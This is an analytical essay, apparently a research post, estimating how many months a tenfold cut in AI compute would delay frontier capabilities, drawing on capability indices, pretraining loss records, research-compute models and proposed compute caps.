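The conversion seems reasonable for a broad average of abilities. Claude Fable 5 led the index when Anthropic released it in June 2026, with a score of 162.5 according to Epoch AI. Nine months earlier, GPT-5 led with 150. If a past tenfold cut had left the frontier nine months behind, the best model in June 2026 would have been about as capable as GPT-5. The 12.5-point difference between the two models is as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

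This assumes that the developer loses compute for pretraining and later training in similar proportions, or can rebalance them as efficiently as before. A rule that limited only pretraining would cut effective compute by less than a factor of ten, because the developer could put its remaining chips into reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek's score by several points without any change to the base model.

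A single ability can fall behind by more or less than the average, because developers choose what to train for. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better at coding than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involved images. Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. A company or government with a tenth of its former compute could use most of it to train models for programming or hacking, and fall behind mainly in other areas. The lag in the abilities that regulators fear most could be considerably shorter than nine months.

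## What happens to the conversion when progress speeds up or stalls?

The delay from a tenfold cut depends on how fast developers progress afterwards, because they have to regain one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute. At the central estimate of 1.3 OOMs a year, this takes about nine months. At twice that pace it takes just over four and a half months, and at half the pace about a year and a half.

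The relevant pace is that of the months after the cut, which nobody can measure in advance. If effective compute grows by g(s) OOMs a year at time s, the lag for a capability that would otherwise have arrived at time t is the value that satisfies

∫ g(s) ds = 1, from s = t to s = t + lag

Suppose the growth rate stays at 1.3 OOMs a year for three months after the cut and then doubles. Developers regain a third of an OOM in the first three months and the rest in the next three, so the lag is six months instead of nine. The central estimate relies mostly on data that end in 2025, so it is too long if progress has sped up since then and too short if progress is about to stall.

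### The breaks in the capability trends

The first break in the trend came in 2024, with the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results from earlier ones. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best on three of the measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

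Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure. It comes from WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the lag may have shrunk less for other abilities.

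The second break came in late 2025, and only for Anthropic. In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, that the 2024 break had been OpenAI's. OpenAI's models sped up and took the lead, so they became the frontier trend, while Anthropic's continued at their old pace for another year before speeding up too. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once, so the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did in 2023.

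METR studied the second break with access to Anthropic's internal data. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The public evidence is mainly AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

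The public data points can be read in other ways. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a sudden jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The jump would have come with Mythos, a class of model above Anthropic's previous largest. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

Growth in time horizons sped up by a similar factor. METR first estimated that they doubled every seven months. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so there is no sign of a further speed-up during the year.

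The table converts these trends into lags, assuming that one OOM still adds nine ECI points and multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, as it did in older model families. The current ECI trend of 16.6 points a year comes from Epoch AI, as cited in Ivanov (2026), *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*.

| Trend | Pace | OOMs per year | Months per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, before reasoning models | about 8 points a year | 0.9 | 13 |
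| ECI, with reasoning models | 16.6 points a year | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| AECI, before October 2025 | about 15 points a year | 1.7 | 7 |
| AECI, since October 2025 | 29 points a year | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Time horizons, first estimate | doubling in 7 months | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Time horizons, November 2026 | doubling in 3.6 months | 2.2 | 5.4 |

The conversion is weakest in its assumption about how many points a tenfold increase in effective training compute adds. If reinforcement learning has raised that gain from nine points to 18, a tenfold cut also removes 18 points. Developers progressing twice as fast would then take as long to regain 18 points as they would have taken to regain nine at the old pace. The older model families used little reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from them whether this has happened.

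### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records

Pretraining loss measures progress without relying on benchmarks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the loss of the company's base models. These are models that have finished pretraining but not the later stages of training. The paper covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out material from OpenAI's own codebase.

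Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the test. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 to 47 percent.

The table combines losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with losses and AECI scores from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

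| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not given |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not given |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | not given |

Loss then hardly moved for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Loss was far lower by GPT-6.2, and lower still in an unreleased internal model.

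Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, with a break in February 2026. They left the internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The earlier slope averages two very different periods, because most of the fall before 2026 came in the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

Progress continued during the flat years in this record. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. At nine points per OOM, the difference equals 2.4 OOMs of effective compute. None of it appears in the loss, because OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse.

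Anthropic replied in December with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, plotted loss from Claude 1 to its latest internal models. Each company tests on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan found that loss misses some improvements in Anthropic's models too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. He concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do rather than the most. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, adds that developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the test.

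According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is less than five times GPT-4's training compute. If the model that led the ECI in June 2026 was one of them, the compute behind the best model had grown by at most 0.2 OOM a year since GPT-4. The ECI rose by 36 points over the same period, equivalent to about 1.2 OOMs a year, so efficiency would have supplied at least 1.0 of that. Some of this apparent efficiency gain may really be the compute of larger models from which the Claude models learned. The lag after a single cut would hardly change, because it depends on the sum of compute and efficiency growth. But developers held to a tenth of their compute would recover faster than they would at the central estimate of 0.7 OOM a year for efficiency.

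### What the two slopes would imply

One can try to read the growth of effective compute off the loss record. Differentiating the power law for loss, with effective compute in place of training compute and L₀ as the irreducible floor, gives

OOMs per year = yearly fall in loss / (2.3 × α × (L − L₀))

If effective compute grew at a steady rate, loss would fall ever more slowly as it neared its floor. So when loss starts falling faster, the growth rate of effective compute must have risen by a larger factor than the rate at which loss falls.

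L comes from OpenAI's record, but α and the floor L₀ are guesses. Experiments on other models suggest that α is between 0.093 and 0.185. L₀ must be below 0.68, because Pachocki expects models' losses to fall into the range from 0.68 to 0.70. The table uses a loss of 0.91 for the slow period and 0.82 for the fast one. Its last row doesn't use the power law. Instead, it counts every 0.028 drop in loss as one OOM of compute, because GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and used perhaps ten times the compute.

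| Assumption | OOMs per year, slow period | OOMs per year, fast period | Months per OOM, slow | Months per OOM, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor 0.3, α = 0.185 | 0.08 | 0.7 | 142 | 17 |
| Floor 0.6, α = 0.093 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 36 | 3.6 |
| One OOM lowers loss by 0.028 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 15 | 2.1 |

None of these numbers is a usable estimate of the delay. A developer that lost nine tenths of its compute in 2024 would not have needed 12 years to recover, because reinforcement learning alone was adding the equivalent of more than two orders of magnitude of compute. The figures for the fast period are also unusable, because the same slope implies a lag of anywhere from two to 17 months.

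The assumption of a single scaling law is also doubtful. Growth of 3.3 or 5.6 OOMs a year is far more than new chips could supply, so most of it would have to come from new methods or data, which could alter the scaling law. Although the slope is good evidence that pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in 2024, it is therefore poor evidence of how many months of progress an OOM represents.

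### AI researchers as the cause

The most consequential explanation is that AI systems now do much of the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI would have to contribute to double the pace of progress at Anthropic. Faster research does not bring more chips, so the entire increase has to come from efficiency. With the central values used here, doubling total progress from 1.3 to 2.6 OOMs a year while compute growth stays at 0.6 means raising efficiency progress from 0.7 to 2.0, almost threefold. Cotra's own range is two- to threefold.

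Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up about 12-fold, which is consistent with that figure, although people may misjudge their own productivity.

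METR credits AI with most of the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the reasons. One Anthropic researcher quoted in METR's report preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic also redacted. Two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned hiring as a leading cause. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) accepts that AI labour drove much of the speed-up but thinks some of it came from reinforcement learning, which allowed more progress for the same effort.

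If progress speeds up because of AI labour, losing an OOM causes a shorter delay, but only down to a limit. After a cut, the best existing models can still help researchers, but no better model arrives until developers pass the old frontier, so they regain the lost OOM at roughly the pace they had on the day of the cut. At 2.6 OOMs a year this takes 4.6 months, and progress then follows the same accelerating path 4.6 months late. This assumes that developers can still run as many AI researchers as before, which would be difficult after a cut in chips.

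### Delayed improvements and one-time gains

gw's account of OpenAI catching up after a two-year stall explains the fall in its loss without any lasting acceleration. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to the break in METR's fit. About five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2, enough time for one or more larger runs.

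On this account, the long-run average is a better guide than either slope. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model with a loss of 0.76 in autumn 2026, loss fell by 0.15, or a little over 0.04 a year, which is twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. Once OpenAI had used up its backlog, an OOM would again be worth about nine months. The account seems to explain OpenAI's loss well, but it cannot explain why capability sped up in 2024, when loss was flat.

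Reinforcement learning can explain the faster progress in 2024. The compute spent on it could catch up with pretraining compute only once, and *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the total effect to move the long-term trend forward by less than a year. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's break from trend in late 2025 was the same one-time effect, a year later.

The gain has lasted longer than a single catch-up should. OpenAI's slope stayed at its higher level after 2024 instead of falling back. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models (models anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated that ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0) when base-model loss stayed the same. That is 52 percent of the rate at which the best such models improved, so about half of their progress came from outside pretraining, a year or more after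 the first reasoning models. However, a straight-line fit could hide a slowdown towards the end, and dprkay thinks the share of compute going to reinforcement learning may now be too high to double again.

### Could the acceleration be an artefact?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's loss curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports the concern and doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. One criticism is that the test consists of code and recent models train more heavily on code, so their loss on the test could drop sharply without a similar improvement elsewhere.

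Ivanov's results weaken this criticism. He measured the loss of open-weight models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, and the three measures agreed closely enough that his result did not depend on which he used. This test is indirect, because OpenAI may have shifted its training data further towards code than the developers of these models did.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that puts more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, which raises the loss of an equally good model. An uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the fall in 2026.

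dprkay suggests that capability indices may tend towards straight lines because people design benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks. But benchmarks, time horizons and pretraining loss are very different measures that all show faster progress at some point since 2024. An artefact in one could exaggerate the acceleration but would probably not account for all of it.

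### What could slow progress down

Progress could also slow, most obviously if developers run out of good training data. Patel and Han point out that leading developers train models on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of training compute, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Training on this much data means they would run out sooner.

The power law would stop holding if the supply of data were fixed. Suppose the loss above the floor is 0.30, with half due to the model's limited size and half to the limited amount of data, and each half shrinks with an exponent of 0.37. A developer with plenty of data can use extra compute to reduce both halves, but one who can't get more data can only enlarge the model, which leaves the second half unchanged.

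| Increase in compute | Loss above floor, data growing | Loss above floor, data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 times | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 100 times | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 times | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The first tenfold increase in compute works almost as well as before, but the third produces only about a third of the earlier gain. After that, a tenfold cut would reduce capability only slightly. Recovering the lost capability would be no quicker, though, because developers with and without the cut would face the same diminishing returns.

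The delay would be longer if the shortage also stopped data from improving. In Patel and Han's small experiments, better data accounted for about two thirds of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency progress fell by that share, from 0.7 to 0.24 OOM a year, regaining an OOM would take 14 months instead of nine. Patel and Han have no particular reason to think this will happen. Developers already widely use synthetic data, and automated researchers could test ways of selecting data much faster than people can.

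Money and electric power limit c, the growth in compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projected that compute would stay on trend until 2026, when the first one-gigawatt sites for a single AI company would be complete. Another fivefold increase with equally efficient chips would take five gigawatts. If spending stopped growing and only better chips added compute, c would eventually fall to about 0.13. With efficiency progress at 0.5, the value suggested earlier for a period without larger runs, the lag would be 19 months.

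Budgets also limit AI-assisted research. dprkay cites OpenAI data in which the top tenth of researchers by usage each consumed at least $7,500 worth of model output a day by August 2026, about twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of that, usage can double only a few more times before the expense becomes hard to sustain.

### Months per OOM under each explanation

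| What happens after the cut | OOMs per year | Months per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research keeps progress at twice the central pace | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| The loss record misleads, but the current ECI trend is right and continues | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| OpenAI's backlog is used up and the central pace returns | 1.3 | 9 |
| The gain from reinforcement learning is used up and the pace of 2023 returns | 0.9 | 13 |
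| Training data stop improving | 0.84 | 14 |
| Spending on compute stops growing | 0.63 | 19 |

Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP instead of release date, which would help tell these explanations apart. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the fall, which would continue only as long as compute kept growing. If they lay well below the curve, better methods or data would be responsible.

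The next few models will also help show which pace of progress is holding. Cutting loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent slope, but about 20 months at the average since GPT-4. The internal model that already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 is slight evidence for the faster pace. For reinforcement learning, the yearly rise in ECI among models with equal base loss, calculated separately for each half-year, would help show whether the gain is continuing. If it was a one-time gain, that rate would decline.

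Evidence on AI-assisted research exists but is not public. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each. Publishing even the growth rates would show how much of the acceleration is not explained by growth in compute.

Until then, about seven months per OOM seems a better working value for a cut in 2027 than the nine months derived from older data, and it is close to what the current ECI trend implies. Four and a half months is plausible if AI systems are already doing most of the research. A delay of more than a year would require a slowdown, and there was no clear sign of one by December 2026.

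## Would less compute also slow the discovery of better methods?

The lags calculated so far hold only if developers keep finding better methods at the usual pace. A limit on final training runs would leave developers the chips they need for this research, but having fewer chips overall would slow the research too.

Researchers test a new method by training models with and without it. They run existing models to write, sort and grade training data. AI systems also do a growing share of the research work, and they need chips to run. The compute used for all this is called research compute.

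Small experiments often can't replace large ones. Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning training, which would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2 but probably matters a great deal for one the size of GPT-4 or GPT-5. Researchers could have had the idea years earlier, but they would have needed a large run to find out that it worked.

### The share of compute that goes to research

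The best public estimate, by Josh You of Epoch AI, is that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and training compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90 percent went to experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape the weights of a released product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this estimate and notes similar ratios for Chinese companies and for Ai2's open OLMo 3 models. In 2025, about half of OpenAI's total compute went to serving users. If the 2024 ratio still held, experiments took about 45 percent of the total and final runs about 5 percent.

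The 64 percent in the illustrative budget by Larsen and Dean is not directly comparable, because it also includes final training runs.

Outsiders don't know how much compute AI companies use to run AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Because a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and it could have ended anywhere from a few percent to most of the total.

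### Research labour and research compute

Economists usually model the discovery of new methods with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in general. In a version for AI, the yearly growth of efficiency A is

growth of A = k × R^p / A^q

R is research effort, p is how strongly progress responds to more effort, and k is a constant. The term A^q stands for ideas getting harder to find as the easy ones run out. Research effort combines labour L and research compute E:

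R = L^(1−m) × E^m

The weight m, between zero and one, determines how much a loss of chips reduces research effort. If m is 0.5, a company that quadruples its research compute but keeps the same staff doubles its research effort.

Efficiency grows steadily only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. Over the long run, efficiency therefore grows p/q times as fast as research effort. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for p/q at OpenAI, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

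### Three cases for a tenfold cut

Suppose research compute falls to a tenth, the number of researchers stays the same, and p is 1. If researchers can fully make up for the missing chips, for example by planning experiments more carefully, m is zero and efficiency keeps growing at 0.5 OOM a year, the value suggested earlier for a period without larger training runs. If m is 0.5, progress slows by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. If compute is the only bottleneck, m is 1 and progress slows tenfold.

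| Case | Efficiency growth with compute held at a tenth, OOMs per year | Efficiency gain in the first year | Years to regain the old frontier | Eventual lag if compute starts growing again at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour substitutes fully (m = 0) | 0.50 | 3.2 times | 2 | 9 months |
| Square root (m = 0.5) | 0.16 | 1.4 times | 6.3 | 14 months |
| Compute is the sole bottleneck (m = 1) | 0.05 | 1.1 times | 20 | 18 months |

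Buterin's cut would end after a year or two, so the longer recovery times mainly show how much recovery time depends on m. They are also based on a constant reduced rate, whereas in the equation the rate would keep falling, because ideas get harder to find while research effort stays the same.

If compute starts growing again immediately, the slowdown in research is temporary. Research effort stays m OOMs below the path it would have followed, but it grows as fast as before, so efficiency progress eventually returns to its old rate. By then, efficiency is about m OOMs behind, in addition to the one OOM of missing training compute. Developers must make up 1 + m OOMs at 1.3 OOMs a year, so the lag only doubles even when compute is the sole bottleneck (m = 1).

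A company could also cut experiments more than final training runs. Suppose it uses 10 units of compute for final runs and 90 for experiments, and a cut leaves it with 10 in total. It could still do a final run of the old size if it stopped all experiments. If it split the 10 units evenly instead, its final run would lose half its compute, or 0.3 OOM, and its experiments would shrink 18-fold. With m at 0.5, efficiency would grow by 0.12 OOM a year, and the company would regain the old frontier in about two and a half years instead of 6.3. This assumes that a developer can do a large final run with few experiments beforehand, which is doubtful for a new design but more plausible for a repeat of a known one.

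### Evidence on substitution

One can estimate m from what companies spend. If a dollar spent on chips brought more progress than a dollar on salaries, a sensible company would shift money to chips until the two were equally useful. If companies do this, an input's weight equals its share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If chips accounted for most of the rest, m would be about 0.67.

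Other estimates of compute's weight are lower. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI of 0.33 for compute and 0.67 for labour. Greenblatt's model, as described by Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. That implies nearly the same weights as Greenblatt's model, because 3.5^0.55 is about 2.

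| Basis | Weight on compute (m) | Slowdown from a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for OpenAI used by Whitfill and colleagues | 0.33 | 2.1 times |
| Greenblatt's model | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Kwa's guess | 0.45 | 2.8 times |
| Share of spending | about 0.67 | 4.6 times |

All of these describe small changes around the present mix of people and chips, but a tenfold cut is large. If labour and compute are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, m rises as chips become scarce and the slowdown is worse than the table suggests. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out in 2025 whether they are complements. If a company can easily substitute one for the other, it should buy many more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, the results were inconclusive.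 The data were poor, and it was unclear whether researchers need larger experiments as the models they work on grow. If they do, a given stock of chips supports fewer useful experiments each year.

The paper suggests better tests. A company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or use AI labour in place of people. The cheapest option would be to ask its research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. None of these would directly test a tenfold loss, but the answers would narrow the range for m considerably.

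A related debate is about what would happen if AI systems multiplied research labour while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that a shortage of compute would become a serious obstacle only in the late stages of such an explosion. This is somewhat relevant to a compute cut, because having ten times as many researchers or a tenth as many chips leaves each researcher with a tenth of the compute. If tenfold labour still brought much faster progress, researchers could also cope fairly well after a tenfold cut. With Greenblatt's weights, ten times the labour speeds research up by a factor of 3.5, and a tenth of the compute slows it down by a factor of 2.8.

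The newest evidence, Anthropic's recent acceleration, is disputed. METR attributed 80 percent of it to AI. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more research compute, since untested ideas are worth little. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share below half and concludes that the case for restricting research compute is stronger than it would be if METR's figure were right. His argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and figures for its actual research compute would be more convincing.

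### Forecasts for slower growth in compute

Whitfill and colleagues modelled METR's time horizons under the extreme assumption that compute is the only input to research. In their model, if training compute and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth halves the growth of time horizons. In an alternative version that gives human labour a weight of 0.67, halving compute growth still reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45 percent.

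The paper then uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly its historical pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A model with an even chance of completing a month-long task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes such tasks 80 percent of the time is delayed by seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more, because a larger part of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The delay for week-long tasks is about two years if each doubling of compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same factor. It rises to seven years if the returns shrink as compute grows, and the paper finds weak signs that they do.

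The forecast's dates are already out of date, because time horizons now double about twice as fast as it assumed. If time horizons grew strictly in proportion to compute, compute growth would have had to speed up just as much, but growth in OpenAI's total compute did not speed up that way through the end of 2025. Something else must have contributed, probably reinforcement learning and AI labour. The paper's forecast explicitly excludes the possibility that AI researchers could drive progress without more chips, so m = 1 is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

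### AI researchers need chips too

The three cases held labour fixed. This was reasonable when people did all the research, because the number of researchers didn't depend on the number of chips. But AI systems that do research need chips to run, so a tenfold cut in chips also cuts AI labour tenfold, unless the company moves chips from other uses.

Greenblatt gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiments a weight of 0.45. Suppose AI systems account for half of labour's weight. A tenfold cut in compute then acts on 0.45 for experiments plus 0.275 for AI labour, so research slows by a factor of 10^0.725, or 5.3. If AI systems did all the research, the weights would add up to one and progress would slow tenfold, however easily labour and experiments could replace each other. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, applies the same reasoning to the United States, which has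 about nine times China's AI compute, and argues that this lead gives it a growing advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves.

A published estimate for this situation is close to the first of those figures. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports that the AI Futures Project expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration driven by AI systems doing AI research, to go about five times faster for each tenfold increase in compute. A tenfold cut would therefore make it about five times slower, which corresponds to a total weight of 0.7 on chips.

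Better AI researchers could make up for having fewer of them running. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives from older studies that raising a model's ECI by one point has the same effect as adding about 16 to 35 percent more AI researchers. A model 8 to 15 points better would therefore do as much research on a tenth of the chips. At the current trend of 16.6 points a year, the frontier takes six to eleven months to advance that far. But after a cut, developers get this benefit only once they have passed the old frontier, and by then the cut has already done most of its damage.

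Improvement could in principle sustain itself without new chips if each better model sped up research enough to produce the next one sooner. By the paper's calculation, this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 percent per ECI point. Its rough estimate of the gain since coding agents appeared is 9 percent per point, and the gain is rising. The 15 percent threshold assumes that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 ECI points. If it added nine, the value from the Llama families, the threshold would be about 26 percent. On present evidence, developers held to a tenth of their compute would slow down over time.

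### The estimate by Larsen and Dean

Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their compute and to shift much of it from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64 percent of compute to about 20, and serving customers rises from 19 percent to 51. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

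Going from 64 percent to 15 percent is a 4.3-fold cut, or 0.63 OOM, well short of tenfold. Two simple calculations show what a one-year delay would require. If progress depended only on research compute, and a company's total compute quadrupled each year, the delay would be the time compute takes to grow 4.3-fold, which is 12 or 13 months. If instead we use the AI Futures Project's fivefold slowdown per OOM, a 4.3-fold cut makes progress about 2.8 times slower, so a one-year delay implies that the explosion would otherwise have taken about seven months from the start of the cap. The estimate is consistent with either calculation, but the second depends heavily on how long the same progress would have taken without a cap. If it would have taken two years, the delay would be three and a half years.

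A serious weakness of the cap is that it limits a share of compute rather than an amount. A company whose total compute quadruples each year would regain its pre-cap research compute after 13 months. Serving more customers could also bring in revenue to buy more chips. A company that now spends less than 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research would have less research compute to give up. For a company that split its compute evenly between users and research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the cut would be at most 3.3-fold.

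Enforcement is also difficult. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases. A company could label such work as something else, or do it on computers outside the audit. Larsen and Dean consider their basic auditing method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent might be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than it reported. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and are not very confident in any particular detail.

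Restricting which models may do research would also slow it down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months. Researchers lose little because they keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) expect a compute cap to slow progress immediately and waiting periods to help more in the long run, and would ideally combine the two.

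### Reasons to expect a smaller slowdown

A shortage of compute could lead companies to put more effort into efficiency. A company with plenty of chips assigns many of its researchers to products or to running ever larger clusters. If it lost nine tenths of its chips, efficiency would become its most urgent problem. Suppose the share of its researchers working on efficiency rose from a fifth to all of them. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, this fivefold increase would speed up efficiency research 2.4 times, offsetting most of the 2.8-fold slowdown from the lost compute. The speedup would probably be smaller at leading companies, where more than a fifth of researchers are likely to be working on efficiency already because it lets the company train a better model on the same chips.

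Some evidence suggests that many discoveries need little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute needed to develop each. It concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow innovation greatly. However, among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year. A tenfold cut is about 3.3 doublings, so a developer with a tenth of the compute could still run experiments of the size that was typical about three years earlier. The catalogue covers only successful pretraining innovations and leaves out the failed experiments that researchers had to run to find them.

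Progress may also slow only after a delay. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in May 2025, guessed that AI progress would slow perhaps two to three years after compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues expect research to adjust within months, though somewhat more slowly when compute growth is falling. If Greenblatt is right, developers might keep making progress during a one-year restriction mostly by using ideas they already had.

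But his guess is about slower growth, in which developers keep all the chips they have bought and have time to find better uses for them. In the same essay, he estimated that companies could increase reinforcement learning to about 30 times what o3 had used without buying more chips. A tenfold cut would immediately remove most of that room. Developers would still have untested ideas, but only a tenth of the hardware to test them on.

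### A working value

If a limit applies only to final training runs, researchers keep their chips, so 0.5 OOM a year remains a reasonable rate of efficiency progress. If all chips are cut in 2027, a slowdown of three to five times seems most likely. Three is about right if people still do most of the research that matters, and five if AI systems do a large part of it. A fourfold slowdown would leave about 0.12 OOM a year, so developers held to a tenth of their compute would become about a third more efficient in a year, instead of three times as efficient. If AI systems had already doubled or tripled the pace of progress before the cut, the rate after it would also be two or three times as high, but more of the research would then depend on chips.

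## What do developers with a tenth of the compute show?

Some developers already train their models with about a tenth of the compute that leading American companies use, which allows a rough check on the formula. If the gap stays tenfold and both sides progress at the same pace, the follower's delay in reaching each level of capability should equal the time effective compute takes to grow by one order of magnitude (OOM). At the rates measured so far, that is roughly five to thirteen months. For early 2026, which has the best data, the delay is more likely seven to nine months, based on growth of 1.8 OOMs a year (the current ECI trend) and 1.3 OOMs a year (the central estimate).

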